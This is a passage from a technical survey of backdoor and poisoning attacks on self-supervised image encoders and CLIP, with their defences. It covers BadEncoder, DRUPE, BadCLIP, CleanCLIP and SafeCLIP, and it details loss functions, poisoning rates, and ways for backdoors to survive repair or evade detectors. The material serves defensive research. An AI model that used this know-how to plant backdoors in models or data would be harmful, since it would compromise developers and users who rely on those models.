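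Both changes reduced ASR to about chance, which is 1% for 100 classes. In the strip example, a crop that keeps 80% of the picture is 1.6 long and starts between 0 and 0.4. Every such crop covers the stretch from 0.4 to 1.6, which includes the trigger and more than half of the object, so no crop shows one without the other.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a gentler version, localised cropping, which takes both crops from nearby regions. On the strip, crops that show only the object start at 0.5 or earlier, and crops that show only the trigger start at 1.1 or later. If the two crops had to start within 0.5 of each other, one could never show only the object while the other showed only the trigger. In their experiments, localised cropping lowered ASR but also made the encoder less useful.

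The loss of accuracy is large because the encoder learns most of its ordinary knowledge from the same crops. It matches a trigger to a dog in the same way that it matches a dog's head to its legs. The experiment is therefore not conclusive, since an encoder that has lost 23 or 30 points of accuracy may have become worse at learning any link. The result with large crops is still informative. Both views then contained the trigger together with the target object, which Saha and colleagues thought was the reason SSL-Backdoor works, yet the backdoor failed to form. It might have formed with SSL-Backdoor's own images, which contain no second object.

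### What a second research group found

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues re-ran all six attacks to find out whether the owner of a data set could poison it and later recognise encoders trained on it without permission. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, and trained for 600 rounds with the same four contrastive methods and ResNet-18. They then tested four of the attacks on ImageNet-100.

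The table sets their results beside those of Chen and colleagues. Each entry is the range of ASR across the four methods, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 40–69 | 13–39 | 34–70 | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | Not tested | About 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
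| CorruptEncoder | Not tested | About 10 | 20–55 | Not tested |
| CTRL | 11–22 | 10–98 | 0–5 | Near chance |
| BLTO | 99 | 91–93 | 32–78 | About 10 points below CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment | 73–86 | Above 88 | 65–97 | 85 to nearly 100 |

An encoder without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 if the test set includes triggered trucks, so the two attacks at that level did not work.

Noisy Alignment is the only attack that was strong in both groups' tests on both data sets. Dai and colleagues' higher figures may come from their higher poisoning rate. Noisy Alignment's attack success rate fluctuated noticeably during training on ImageNet-100.

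BLTO also remained effective, but Dai and colleagues did not subtract the ASR of a clean encoder. Their other measurements suggest that this omission matters, because BLTO's trigger made the predicted labels of different images more alike even with clean encoders. The average similarity rose by 0.11 to 0.17 for encoders trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10, and by 0.06 to 0.11 for encoders trained on STL-10, a similar data set without poison.

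Reported results for SSL-Backdoor vary widely. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 5.5%, Chen and colleagues 50.9%, and Dai and colleagues about chance, while Saha and colleagues' false positives amount to 9%. Dai and colleagues attribute their result to the patch's fixed size, which fills much of a 32-pixel image but very little of a 224-pixel one. The choice of target and trigger probably explains part of the remaining variation. Across Saha and colleagues' ten MoCo v2 runs, false positives ranged from 96 (2%) for a pickup truck to 1,480 (30%) for a tabby cat, so one run with one target is weak evidence of how well the attack works.

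CTRL's results differ just as much. Li and colleagues tested a trigger of the same type on ImageNet-100 and reported attack success rates (ASRs) between 42% and 48%, but Chen and colleagues found at most 4.7%. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, CTRL had an ASR of 97.9% on SimCLR and no effect on MoCo v2. They suggest that MoCo v2 resists the trigger because of its momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network. This is doubtful, because BYOL also has a momentum encoder and CTRL's ASR on it was about 66%. Blur augmentation is a more likely explanation, since CTRL reached 40% on MoCo v2 when Chen and colleagues removed the blur.

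The complete failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues argue that both attacks assume the target class is missing from the encoder's training data, and that thousands of clean trucks in the data interfere with the link between trigger and target. But Zhang and colleagues' best results, 96.2% for CorruptEncoder and 76.7% for PoisonedEncoder, came from the one test that used the same 100 classes for pre-training and the downstream task. CorruptEncoder+ also sometimes worked in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the training data included the target class.

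Image size may be the real reason. Both attacks put two subjects into one picture, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels on each side, although Noisy Alignment worked despite the same limit. Dai and colleagues dropped the two attacks before moving on to ImageNet-100, so they never tested them on the kind of images on which Zhang and colleagues had reported success.

A trigger can affect the encoder even when its ASR is low. Dai and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of images from different classes, with and without the trigger. SSL-Backdoor's trigger raised the average similarity by 0.16 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, and by 0.03 to 0.04 on encoders trained on three other data sets. The backdoor had drawn the triggered images together, but often not far enough to change their predicted class. ASR does not measure this shift because it counts only the images that cross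 a class boundary, but a data owner can use the shift as a weak signature.

Noisy Alignment, the most reliable attack, also produces the most conspicuous poisoned images. Dai and colleagues compared poisoned CIFAR-10 images with the originals on a scale where 1 means identical structure. CTRL and BLTO scored 0.95, while Noisy Alignment scored 0.12 because its images are visibly two pictures stuck together. Anybody who looked at one would notice, but Saha and colleagues point out that checking a large unlabelled collection by eye takes about as much work as labelling it, which contrastive training is meant to avoid.

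## Image-text models: captions as the attacker's labels

An attacker who poisons an image-only encoder has to put the target class in the picture, either by choosing photographs of that class or by combining one with the trigger. CLIP and similar models learn from images with captions, so the attacker can name the target class in the caption instead. For example, the attacker can put a patch on a photograph of a horse, caption it "a banana on a table" and post the pair online, where a company gathering training data may collect it.

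### What a caption gives back to the attacker

Picking the right caption for an image out of a batch is classification with the captions as temporary classes, so a false caption acts much like the false label in BadNets. Suppose the patched horse's vector has a similarity of 0.1 to each of four captions, and the temperature is 0.1. The banana caption then gets a probability of 1/4, and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the similarity to the banana caption to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. The poisoned photographs have only the patch in common, so the image encoder learns to move the vector of any image with the patch towards captions about bananas.

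Captions don't give the attacker all the control that class labels do. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that CLIP can fit a false image-caption pair by moving the image's vector towards the caption's or by moving the caption's vector towards the image's. Only the first plants a backdoor in the image encoder. They therefore used many different captions about the target, because it is easier for the model to change its response to one patch than to hundreds of sentences.

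The attacker also does not control the final list of classes. If none of the developer's sentences for zero-shot classification mentions a banana, the model assigns a triggered image to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's.

### One chosen photograph, or any photograph with a patch

Carlini and Terzis collected captions by searching the training data for the name of the target class. A search for "basketball" also finds a caption about a hoop without a net, but most captions fit the class, which was enough for the attack to work. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of three million captioned images from the web. They tested two attacks, which later summaries sometimes confuse.

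| | Attack on one chosen photograph | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | The same photograph with several false captions | Different photographs with the same patch and false captions |
| What the model gets wrong | That photograph | Any image with the patch |
| Poisoned share of CC3M | 3 images, or one millionth | 300 images, or one ten-thousandth |
| Zero-shot success | 40% | About 50% |

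The often-quoted figure of one millionth of the data is for the first attack, which has no trigger. The 40% is the share of 32 separately trained models that misclassified their chosen photograph. On 15 million images from YFCC, another web collection, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned examples. On CC3M, the backdoor needed a hundred times as many poisoned images as the first attack to reach a similar success rate.

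Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% poisoning rate with the 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed on average. But a horse image captioned as a banana is a dirty-label example, so the comparison makes captioned data look more vulnerable than it is.

They also asked whether the share of poisoned images matters or only their number. For this they measured how similar triggered images become to one another, which varies less between training runs than ASR does:

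z = (mean similarity of triggered images − mean similarity of clean images) / standard deviation for clean images

The paper's printed formula divides by the variance, but its reported numbers match only if it divides by the standard deviation. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, two triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images, which gives a z of about five. With 300 poisoned images, z hardly changed as the training set grew from 50,000 to three million image-caption pairs. With 75, it fell once the set passed a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters but always worked on one with 30 million.

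If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their proportion, a larger training set offers little protection. This may not hold at the scale of the original CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs, more than a hundred times as many as the largest of these backdoor experiments used.

Later studies measured both higher and lower ASRs. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) also trained on CC3M and measured an ASR of 95.3% with only 75 poisoned images and 98.1% with 300. The higher rates could be due to longer training, 64 rounds instead of 30, or to the wording of the false captions. Their example, "a photo of a banana", is close to the sentence that a zero-shot classifier uses. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) patched 0.05% of the images in several data sets and measured an ASR of 100% on CC3M, 31% on MSCOCO and 1.3%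 on Visual Genome. The last two data sets are far smaller, so the same share meant fewer poisoned images.

Bansal and colleagues also tested an attack with truthful captions, putting the trigger on 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas. The attack success rate was 83.6%, while the equivalent attack on classifiers barely worked.

### Breaking the false pair during training

A patched photograph of a horse still looks like a horse, and a defence can use this resemblance as long as the model hasn't yet learned the attacker's false pair. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces such a defence, called RoCLIP. In every third round of training, RoCLIP ignores each image's own caption and pairs the image with the most similar caption from a changing pool, about 2% of the size of the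 data set. It pairs a clean photograph of a horse with another caption about horses. It pairs a patched one with a caption about horses or a random caption, but rarely with one about bananas, the attacker's target.

RoCLIP also crops, flips, blurs and recolours the images and varies the wording of the captions. On one million pairs from CC3M, 150 of them poisoned, it cut the backdoor's ASR from 78% to 0%. The ASR of the attack on one chosen photograph fell from 93.75% to 12.5%.

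The caption pool may matter less for backdoors than the image changes. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, the attack success rate was 42.3% without a defence, 0.67% with the pool alone and 0.33% with the image and caption changes alone. The trigger patch was always in the top-left corner, where a random crop often removes it. Cropping can help an attacker who hides the target in the same picture as the trigger, but here the target is in the caption.

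The same team's later defence, SafeCLIP, tries to keep poisoned pairs away from CLIP's loss altogether. It works in three steps:

1. For five rounds, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. The patched horse moves closer to other horses, and the banana caption closer to other captions about bananas.
2. It trains once on all the pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss, but changes the weights very little. Matching pairs become somewhat similar, while poisoned pairs stay far apart.
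3. It fits two bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs. Pairs that belong to the upper curve with a probability above 90% form the safe set, and only they train with CLIP's loss. The other images and captions continue to train separately, and the safe set grows by 1% after each round.

On one million pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its share of poisoned pairs was below 0.0004%, down from 0.05%. Running the second step twice raised the share of poisoned pairs in the safe set from 0.09% to 6.8%.

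The table shows ASR in percent. The patch attack poisoned 0.05% of the data, and the others 0.15%.

| Trigger and data set | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CC3M | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint overlay, CC3M | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slight warping of the image, CC3M | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch with truthful captions, CC3M | 58.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint overlay, Visual Genome | 90.3 | 9.6 | 5 |

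Over ten test sets, zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.7 points on average with RoCLIP and rose by 0.9 with SafeCLIP. RoCLIP lost little accuracy in its first experiments, but the comparison with SafeCLIP used a stricter setting that applied the caption pool in every second round. It also trained RoCLIP for 24 rounds instead of 48, because longer training makes RoCLIP more vulnerable, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the shorter training. All these tests used three million image-caption pairs or fewer.

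### Searching the data for poisoned pairs

Some classifier defences look for training examples that the model learns suspiciously fast. Bansal and colleagues adapted one of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, to CLIP. Out of 1,500 poisoned images, it found 65% when the trigger was a patch, 54% when it was a faint overlay, and only three images when the captions were truthful. The model trained with this defence still had an ASR of 99.9% for the patch. The images it missed would have been enough to plant the backdoor, since 75 sufficed in the same team's tests.

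Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that older, general methods for finding outliers detect poisoned CLIP data easily, while existing backdoor detectors fail. The outlier methods compare how densely other examples surround a given example with how densely they surround its neighbours. Cleaning a data set the size of CC3M this way takes about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

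Huang and colleagues also found what they call an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M, which a popular model released by the OpenCLIP project has learned. This finding complicates the other experiments on CC3M, which treat the unaltered data as clean, an assumption that Bansal and colleagues state explicitly.

### CleanCLIP: repair after training

Most developers download a finished model and cannot filter its training data. CleanCLIP repairs such a model by fine-tuning it on clean pairs. Its loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

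loss = λ₁ × CLIP's loss + λ₂ × loss within each type of data

The second part pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself, and each caption towards a reworded copy. It does not use the pairing between images and captions, where the attacker put the false association. Bansal and colleagues tested each part by using 100,000 clean pairs to repair a model trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 patched images.

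| Fine-tuning | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 99.9 |
| CLIP's loss only | 18.5 | 99.8 |
| Loss within each type of data only | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1 | 10.5 |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone left the backdoor almost intact, presumably because clean pairs never contain the patch. Fine-tuning with the other loss removed the backdoor but also damaged the useful links between images and text. Training with both losses from the start on poisoned data also failed, with the patch's attack success rate (ASR) still at 90.7%.

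The result depends on how much clean data the defender has. With 10,000 clean pairs, ASR was 53% for the patch, 5.9% for a faint overlay and 0.2% for a warped image. The patch was the hardest of the three triggers to remove, although it was the easiest for a person to notice. In a more realistic test, the team planted the backdoor in OpenAI's own model. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs lowered ASR from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

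### BadCLIP by Liang and colleagues: a trigger that already resembles the target

Two attacks share the name BadCLIP. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed theirs to survive repair. They assume the attacker controls training, taking a clean CLIP model, fine-tuning it on poisoned pairs and publishing the result.

Before the fine-tuning, the attacker optimises the pattern inside a small patch against the clean model, moving patched images towards both captions about bananas and photographs of real bananas. This is intended to reduce how much the weights must change to complete the backdoor, which leaves less for a scanner to find when it compares the model's behaviour with that of clean models. It is also intended to keep clean photographs of bananas from contradicting what the model has learned about the patch, so that fine-tuning on them does not undo the backdoor.

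Liang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%) and fine-tuned OpenAI's model. The table gives ASR on ImageNet in percent. The first two columns are zero-shot results, and the last is for a linear probe trained on 50,000 clean images.

| Attack | Zero-shot | Zero-shot after CleanCLIP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.3 | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| Faint overlay | 97.7 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
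| TrojanVQA | 98.2 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 89.6 | 99.1 |

TrojanVQA is an older attack on systems that answer questions about images. BadCLIP's attack success rate stayed at 87.2% when the clean image-text pairs used by the CleanCLIP defense came from a different dataset.

Liang and colleagues do not report how often the optimised patch fools the clean model. The objective rewards a patch that a clean CLIP already places near "banana", so some of the 89.6% may come from the patch acting as an ordinary adversarial patch. CleanCLIP could not remove that part because the poisoning did not cause it. The trigger of BLTO, the image-only attack, had the same problem.

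The last column matters for anyone who builds on CLIP. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification and fail with a linear probe. A likely reason is that a false caption moves triggered images close to the sentence about bananas, but not close to photographs of bananas. This would affect a zero-shot classifier, which uses the sentence, but not a linear probe, which learns from the photographs. Liang and colleagues moved their trigger towards both the sentence and the photographs, and theirs is the only attack in the table that works on both kinds of classifier.

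This also casts some doubt on another repair. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled photographs and measured an ASR of at most 0.2%, down from 84–99.9% in zero-shot use. Much of that drop may come from replacing the sentences with a classifier trained on photographs, but the encoder also changed. With the overlay trigger, the average distance between an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.4 in a clean model.

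*Beyond Native Success* (2026) makes the more general point that researchers usually test a CLIP backdoor on the output it was designed for, while a system that reuses the model may depend on a different output.

### BadCLIP by Bai and colleagues: a backdoor in the prompts

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attacks prompt learning, in which a developer replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors tuned on a few labelled images. The attacker offers this tuning as a service and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged.

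Their version uses a small network h that computes new context vectors for every image. The probability of class i for image x is

p(i | x) = exp( sim(f(x), g(h(x), cᵢ)) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( sim(f(x), g(h(x), cⱼ)) / τ )

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and cᵢ the name of the class. A trigger in x changes the image's vector f(x) and, through h, also the text vectors of all the classes. In the other attacks, the sentences stay the same whatever the image shows. The attacker trains h and the trigger, a faint noise pattern, together on 16 labelled images per class.

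On 11 data sets, the average ASR was 99.5% for classes in the tuning data and 99.0% for other classes from the same data sets. Compared with a similar method without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower for the tuning classes and 1.8 points lower for the others. Clean accuracy fell much more for the other classes in a data set of pets, from 97.7% to 84.0%.

The attack works only if the customer also uses the attacker's network h. A customer who compared the encoders' weights with OpenAI's would find no difference, because the backdoor is in h. The trigger is noise over the whole image, so the attacker has to edit the digital file. Since the attacker tunes the noise against a known encoder, it may again work partly as an ordinary adversarial pattern.

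Other attacks add no pattern to the image. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses as its trigger a concept that the model already recognises in an image, much like the clean-image backdoors for detectors. ToxicTextCLIP, described in *Beyond Native Success*, poisons the captions in CLIP's training data.

### Where in the network the backdoor sits

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, traced the backdoor to particular parts of the image encoder. In a transformer encoder, the image's final vector is a sum of contributions from many components, including attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each part separately. The researchers split the vectors of triggered images into these contributions and looked for the ones the backdoor had changed.

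Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, nearly all in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary functions, such as responding to colour or location. Using these findings, He and colleagues repaired the affected heads' contributions while the model was running, or rejected images that disturbed too many heads.

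The difference in location might help explain why CleanCLIP removes overlays more easily than patches, but the two results come from different kinds of model. Bansal and colleagues used a convolutional image encoder, which doesn't have these layers of attention heads and MLPs.

### Defences from late 2025 and 2026

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the whole model without identifying the trigger, whereas *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tries to identify it first. The method compares the suspect model's output with that of an image segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects and was not trained on the poisoned data. Differences between the outputs indicate the trigger and the affected class, and the defender then fine-tunes the suspect model on a small set of data chosen for that backdoor. The experiments used "umbrella" as the target and four kinds of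 trigger, all from 2021 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about triggers tuned to CLIP itself.

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) disturb the poisoned model's vectors and then restore its accuracy with clean pairs. They found earlier repair methods ineffective against simple triggers with a regular structure, so a backdoor can survive repair without an optimised patch like that of Liang and colleagues. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the correlation between backdoors and adversarial perturbations, which also makes the results for optimised triggers hard to interpret.

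*BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, in experiments with five architectures, eleven data sets and nineteen defences. It argues that fine-tuning on clean data can push the weights in the same direction as the backdoor, which would explain why repair fails. These are the attackers' own results, and the poisoning rate is 30 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used.

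All the fine-tuning repairs require access to the model's weights and some clean data. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) addresses users who have neither, for instance because CLIP is a frozen part of a larger system. They cannot remove the backdoor, so they have to detect the trigger in each incoming image.

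## Backdoors inherited from a pre-trained model

An attacker can take a pre-trained encoder, change its weights and publish the altered encoder, as Liang and colleagues did with CLIP. A developer who downloads it may train a classifier on clean, correctly labelled images and still end up with a backdoor.

Attackers who poison an encoder can't assume that the target class already exists in the model, because an encoder has no classes. An attacker who wants triggered images to be classified as stop signs can only choose where the vectors of those images land. The attack then works only if a classifier that somebody else trains later labels that location "stop sign".

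### How BadEncoder moves triggered images

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two attackers. One is a company that trains an encoder and shares it with customers. The other downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Both control training, which makes them stronger than an attacker who can only add images to a training set. Neither can influence the data or classifier of a developer who builds on the encoder. Either attacker needs a clean encoder, unlabelled images and at least one reference image, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet.

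The attack fine-tunes the clean encoder f into a backdoored version f′ with three losses. Here x is an unlabelled image, x ⊕ e the same image with the trigger, r the reference image, and s the cosine similarity of two vectors:

L₀ = −s( f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r) )

L₁ = −s( f′(r), f(r) )

L₂ = −s( f′(x), f(x) )

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of three losses, each averaged over the images. L₀ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. L₁ and L₂ keep the embeddings of the reference image and of ordinary images, respectively, close to those the clean encoder produces.

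Suppose the clean encoder gives a horse and the reference truck a similarity of 0, and a patch on the horse raises this only to 0.1. The table shows the scores four possible encoders would get if all three losses had equal weight.

| What the encoder does | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it was | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | −2.1 |
| Moves the reference truck to the triggered horse | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | −2.1 |
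| Moves every image to the reference truck | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Moves only triggered images to the reference truck | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.0 |

L₀ is equally low in the last three rows. Without L₁, the encoder could move the truck's vector to the horse's, and a later classifier might then label both as horses. Without L₂, it could give every image the same vector, which would make the encoder useless.

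Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another ten-class dataset. With all three losses, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7%. It fell to 59.2% without L₁, and to about 9%, roughly chance, without one of the other two. Removing L₂ also cut clean accuracy from 76% to 50%. The classifier then mislabelled the reference image, so triggered images with similar features got the same wrong label.

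The next table gives ASR in percent for three downstream tasks. Brackets show the ASR of the same trigger on an encoder without a backdoor.

| Encoder | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | House numbers (SVHN) | Objects (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 98.6 (2.8) | 99.1 (37.5) | 99.7 (10.4) |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.9 (5.5) | 99.9 (32.3) | 100.0 (10.2) |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 99.3 (5.4) | 100.0 (20.8) | 99.8 (10.0) |
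| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.8 (2.0) | 100.0 (53.6) | 100.0 (10.1) |

In the first three rows, the bracketed figures for house numbers are high partly because the target, "one", is the most common digit. In the zero-shot row, the target was "zero", which clean CLIP gave as the label for more than half of the triggered images. Jia and colleagues also count triggered images that already belong to the target class, which explains the 10% on STL-10. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. The zero-shot results for house numbers and traffic signs mean little because clean CLIP classified only 12% and 30% of them correctly, which is too inaccurate for practical use. On STL-10, where clean CLIP was 95% accurate, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

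Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor planted through false captions can work in zero-shot classification but fail with a linear probe. BadEncoder worked with both kinds of classifier on CLIP. Its encoder gives a triggered image an embedding close to that of a real photograph of the target class, such as a truck, so any classifier that recognises the photograph will also label the triggered image "truck".

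The older latent backdoor attack also makes a downstream classifier inherit a backdoor, but from a pre-trained classifier. Adapting it to encoders requires many labelled images from the downstream task, and Jia and colleagues found that it had a lower ASR than BadEncoder. BadEncoder does not need images like those the encoder was trained on. With photographs of food as the unlabelled images, its ASR was 93% for traffic signs, 85% for house numbers and 98% for objects.

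### When the downstream task lacks the target class

The downstream classifier gives an image containing the trigger the same label it gives the reference image, which is not necessarily "truck" even if the reference image shows a truck. Jia and colleagues showed this by repeating the attack with three different photographs of trucks.

| Reference image | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Truck 0, which the classifier labels correctly | 99.7 |
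| Truck 1, which it mislabels | 11.6 |
| Truck 2, which it mislabels | 0.2 |
| All three together | 99.2 |

The trigger had an effect even though the ASR was only 0.2%. A tenth of the test images are trucks, so a trigger with no effect would have an ASR of roughly 10%. The trigger must have made the classifier mislabel nearly all the real trucks as well, presumably by moving them to wherever Truck 2 was.

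The same should happen when the downstream task has no class for trucks. For example, a developer might use the encoder to tell cats, dogs and horses apart by comparing each image with one vector per class, at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives invented similarities and the resulting probabilities.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Horse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Cat, 98% |
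| Any triggered animal, now beside the truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Horse, 58% |

The truck looks slightly more like a horse than like a cat or a dog, so the classifier labels every triggered animal a horse. On a test set with equal numbers of each animal, accuracy on triggered images falls to one third. The attacker did not choose "horse" and could not have predicted it, because the label depends on the developer's classes and training images. The usual ASR has no meaning here. A better measure is the share of triggered images that get the most common wrong label. If the developer discarded predictions below 80% confidence, the trigger would cause the classifier to return no prediction.

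In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder with a house number "one" as the reference image, then trained classifiers on top of it for house numbers, objects and traffic signs. The attack success rate was 100% for house numbers. For the other two tasks, which have no class "one", they reported neither a success rate nor the labels given to triggered images.

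Their measurements still support the prediction that most triggered images would share one label. In another encoder backdoored in the same way, the average similarity between two triggered images was 0.99, compared with 0.24 between two clean ones. A classifier will nearly always assign the same label to vectors that similar.

If a small patch sends every image to one class, Neural Cleanse should find it, whichever class that is. It flagged the house-number classifier but not the other two, which suggests that the patch did not send every image to one class in those two. This evidence is weak, because Neural Cleanse also missed all three backdoored classifiers in Jia and colleagues' tests, where the target class did exist.

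An attacker who does not know which tasks an encoder will be used for can plant several backdoors in it. Jia and colleagues put three triggers into one encoder, each aimed at a different downstream task, and measured attack success rates of 93%, 100% and 100%. Each trigger still works as intended only if the downstream task includes its target class.

### DRUPE spreads the poisoned vectors out

An encoder backdoored with BadEncoder maps triggered images to a tight cluster of vectors outside the region where clean images lie. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between clean and triggered vectors was 14 times the gap between two random halves of the clean data. They designed an attack, DRUPE, that removes both the tight clustering and the separation from clean images.

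DRUPE measures the gap by projecting all the vectors onto random lines and comparing the positions of clean and triggered images on each line. Suppose three clean images lie at 1, 2 and 3 on one line and three triggered images at 7, 8 and 9. Matching them in order gives a distance of 6. Training could cut this distance to 0.6 by shrinking the whole space tenfold, without mixing the two groups. DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean images, which would also shrink tenfold, from 0.82 to 0.082. The ratio stays at about 7.3, so training can lower it only by moving the triggered images in among the clean ones.

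BadEncoder makes triggered images clump together because it pulls them all towards one or a few reference images. DRUPE makes many altered copies of the reference images, keeps them close to where a clean encoder puts them, and pulls each triggered image only towards the nearest copy. A further loss pushes triggered images away from one another. The triggered images then spread over an area that approximates the target class.

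The table gives averages over nine combinations of encoder and downstream task.

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Similarity between two triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between two clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance from clean images, relative to their spread | 12.3 | 0.8 |

A backdoor in an encoder therefore does not need to produce an obvious clump of vectors, and two detection methods that look for such signs failed to detect DRUPE. Spreading the vectors also makes the attack less dependent on a good reference image. DRUPE's ASR was close to 70% even when all three reference images were unusual examples of their class, whereas BadEncoder failed with a single badly chosen image of a truck.

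BadEncoder and DRUPE probably also behave differently when the target class is missing. BadEncoder's triggered images should nearly all get the same wrong label, but the embeddings of DRUPE's triggered images are almost as varied as those of clean images, so the images could fall into several classes. Tao and colleagues did not test this.

Most of these results come from classifiers that leave the encoder unchanged. When Tao and colleagues instead trained the whole model on the downstream data, DRUPE's ASR fell from 96.7% to 48.6%. They compare this to training a new model from scratch, but a new model's ASR would be near chance, about 10% for a ten-class task, so about half of the backdoor's effect survived. They also argue that few users have the resources to retrain a large encoder in full. That may be true of someone who adds a small classifier to CLIP, but developers of object detectors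 commonly update much of the pre-trained network.

### Invisible triggers that the encoder does not ignore

BadEncoder and DRUPE both use a visible square. Tao and colleagues did not use subtler triggers because earlier work had found they succeed only about 10% of the time on encoders. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why these triggers usually fail, then built INACTIVE, an attack with an invisible trigger that works.

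When existing triggers were used in BadEncoder's procedure, two Instagram-style colour filters had average attack success rates of 26% and 21%, and the faint frequency pattern from CTRL had 29%. Filters and similar triggers work well on ordinary classifiers, but contrastive training teaches an encoder to give an image and its recoloured copy nearly the same vector. A colour filter produces something close to another recoloured copy, so the encoder has already learned to ignore it.

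Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem. If an encoder is perfectly trained, so that all altered copies of an image have a similarity of 1, then no alteration of that kind can serve as a trigger. The attacker needs the clean image to stay where it is while the triggered one moves to the reference image, but the two share a vector. An encoder therefore cannot be completely invariant to recolouring and also have a backdoor with a recolouring trigger. However, an attacker who controls training can make the encoder less invariant, and the theorem does not rule out a backdoor in that case.

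INACTIVE uses a small network to generate the trigger for each image, and trains that network and the encoder in turn. The trigger has to satisfy three conditions:

- Its colours must differ from those that the usual training alterations produce.
- The image must look almost the same as before.
- The encoder must place the image near the reference image.

The average attack success rate (ASR) across six combinations of encoder and downstream task was 99.1%, and clean accuracy stayed within a point of a clean encoder's. The altered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.96 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical structure, compared with 0.84 for BadEncoder's patch. The average ASR was 98.7% on Google's ImageNet encoder.

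The attacker must know exactly which alterations the original training used. This is realistic for a company that trained the encoder itself, or when the training recipe is published. Zhang and colleagues also compare their results with those of attacks that only poison data, but they acknowledge that the threat models differ, so their better results there are weak evidence that their method is better. Their main comparison also omits the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, which matters because, as with BLTO, a trigger optimised against a particular encoder may work partly as an ordinary adversarial pattern.

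Other attacks hide the trigger in different ways. *GhostEncoder* (2023) has the same aims as BadEncoder but uses a second network to hide information in each image, much like a watermark, so the trigger is not a fixed patch. *DSBA* (2026) is another stealthy attack on self-supervised encoders. The attacker must add all such triggers by editing the digital image, because a camera would probably lose them.

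### Fine-tuning a poisoned detector on clean images

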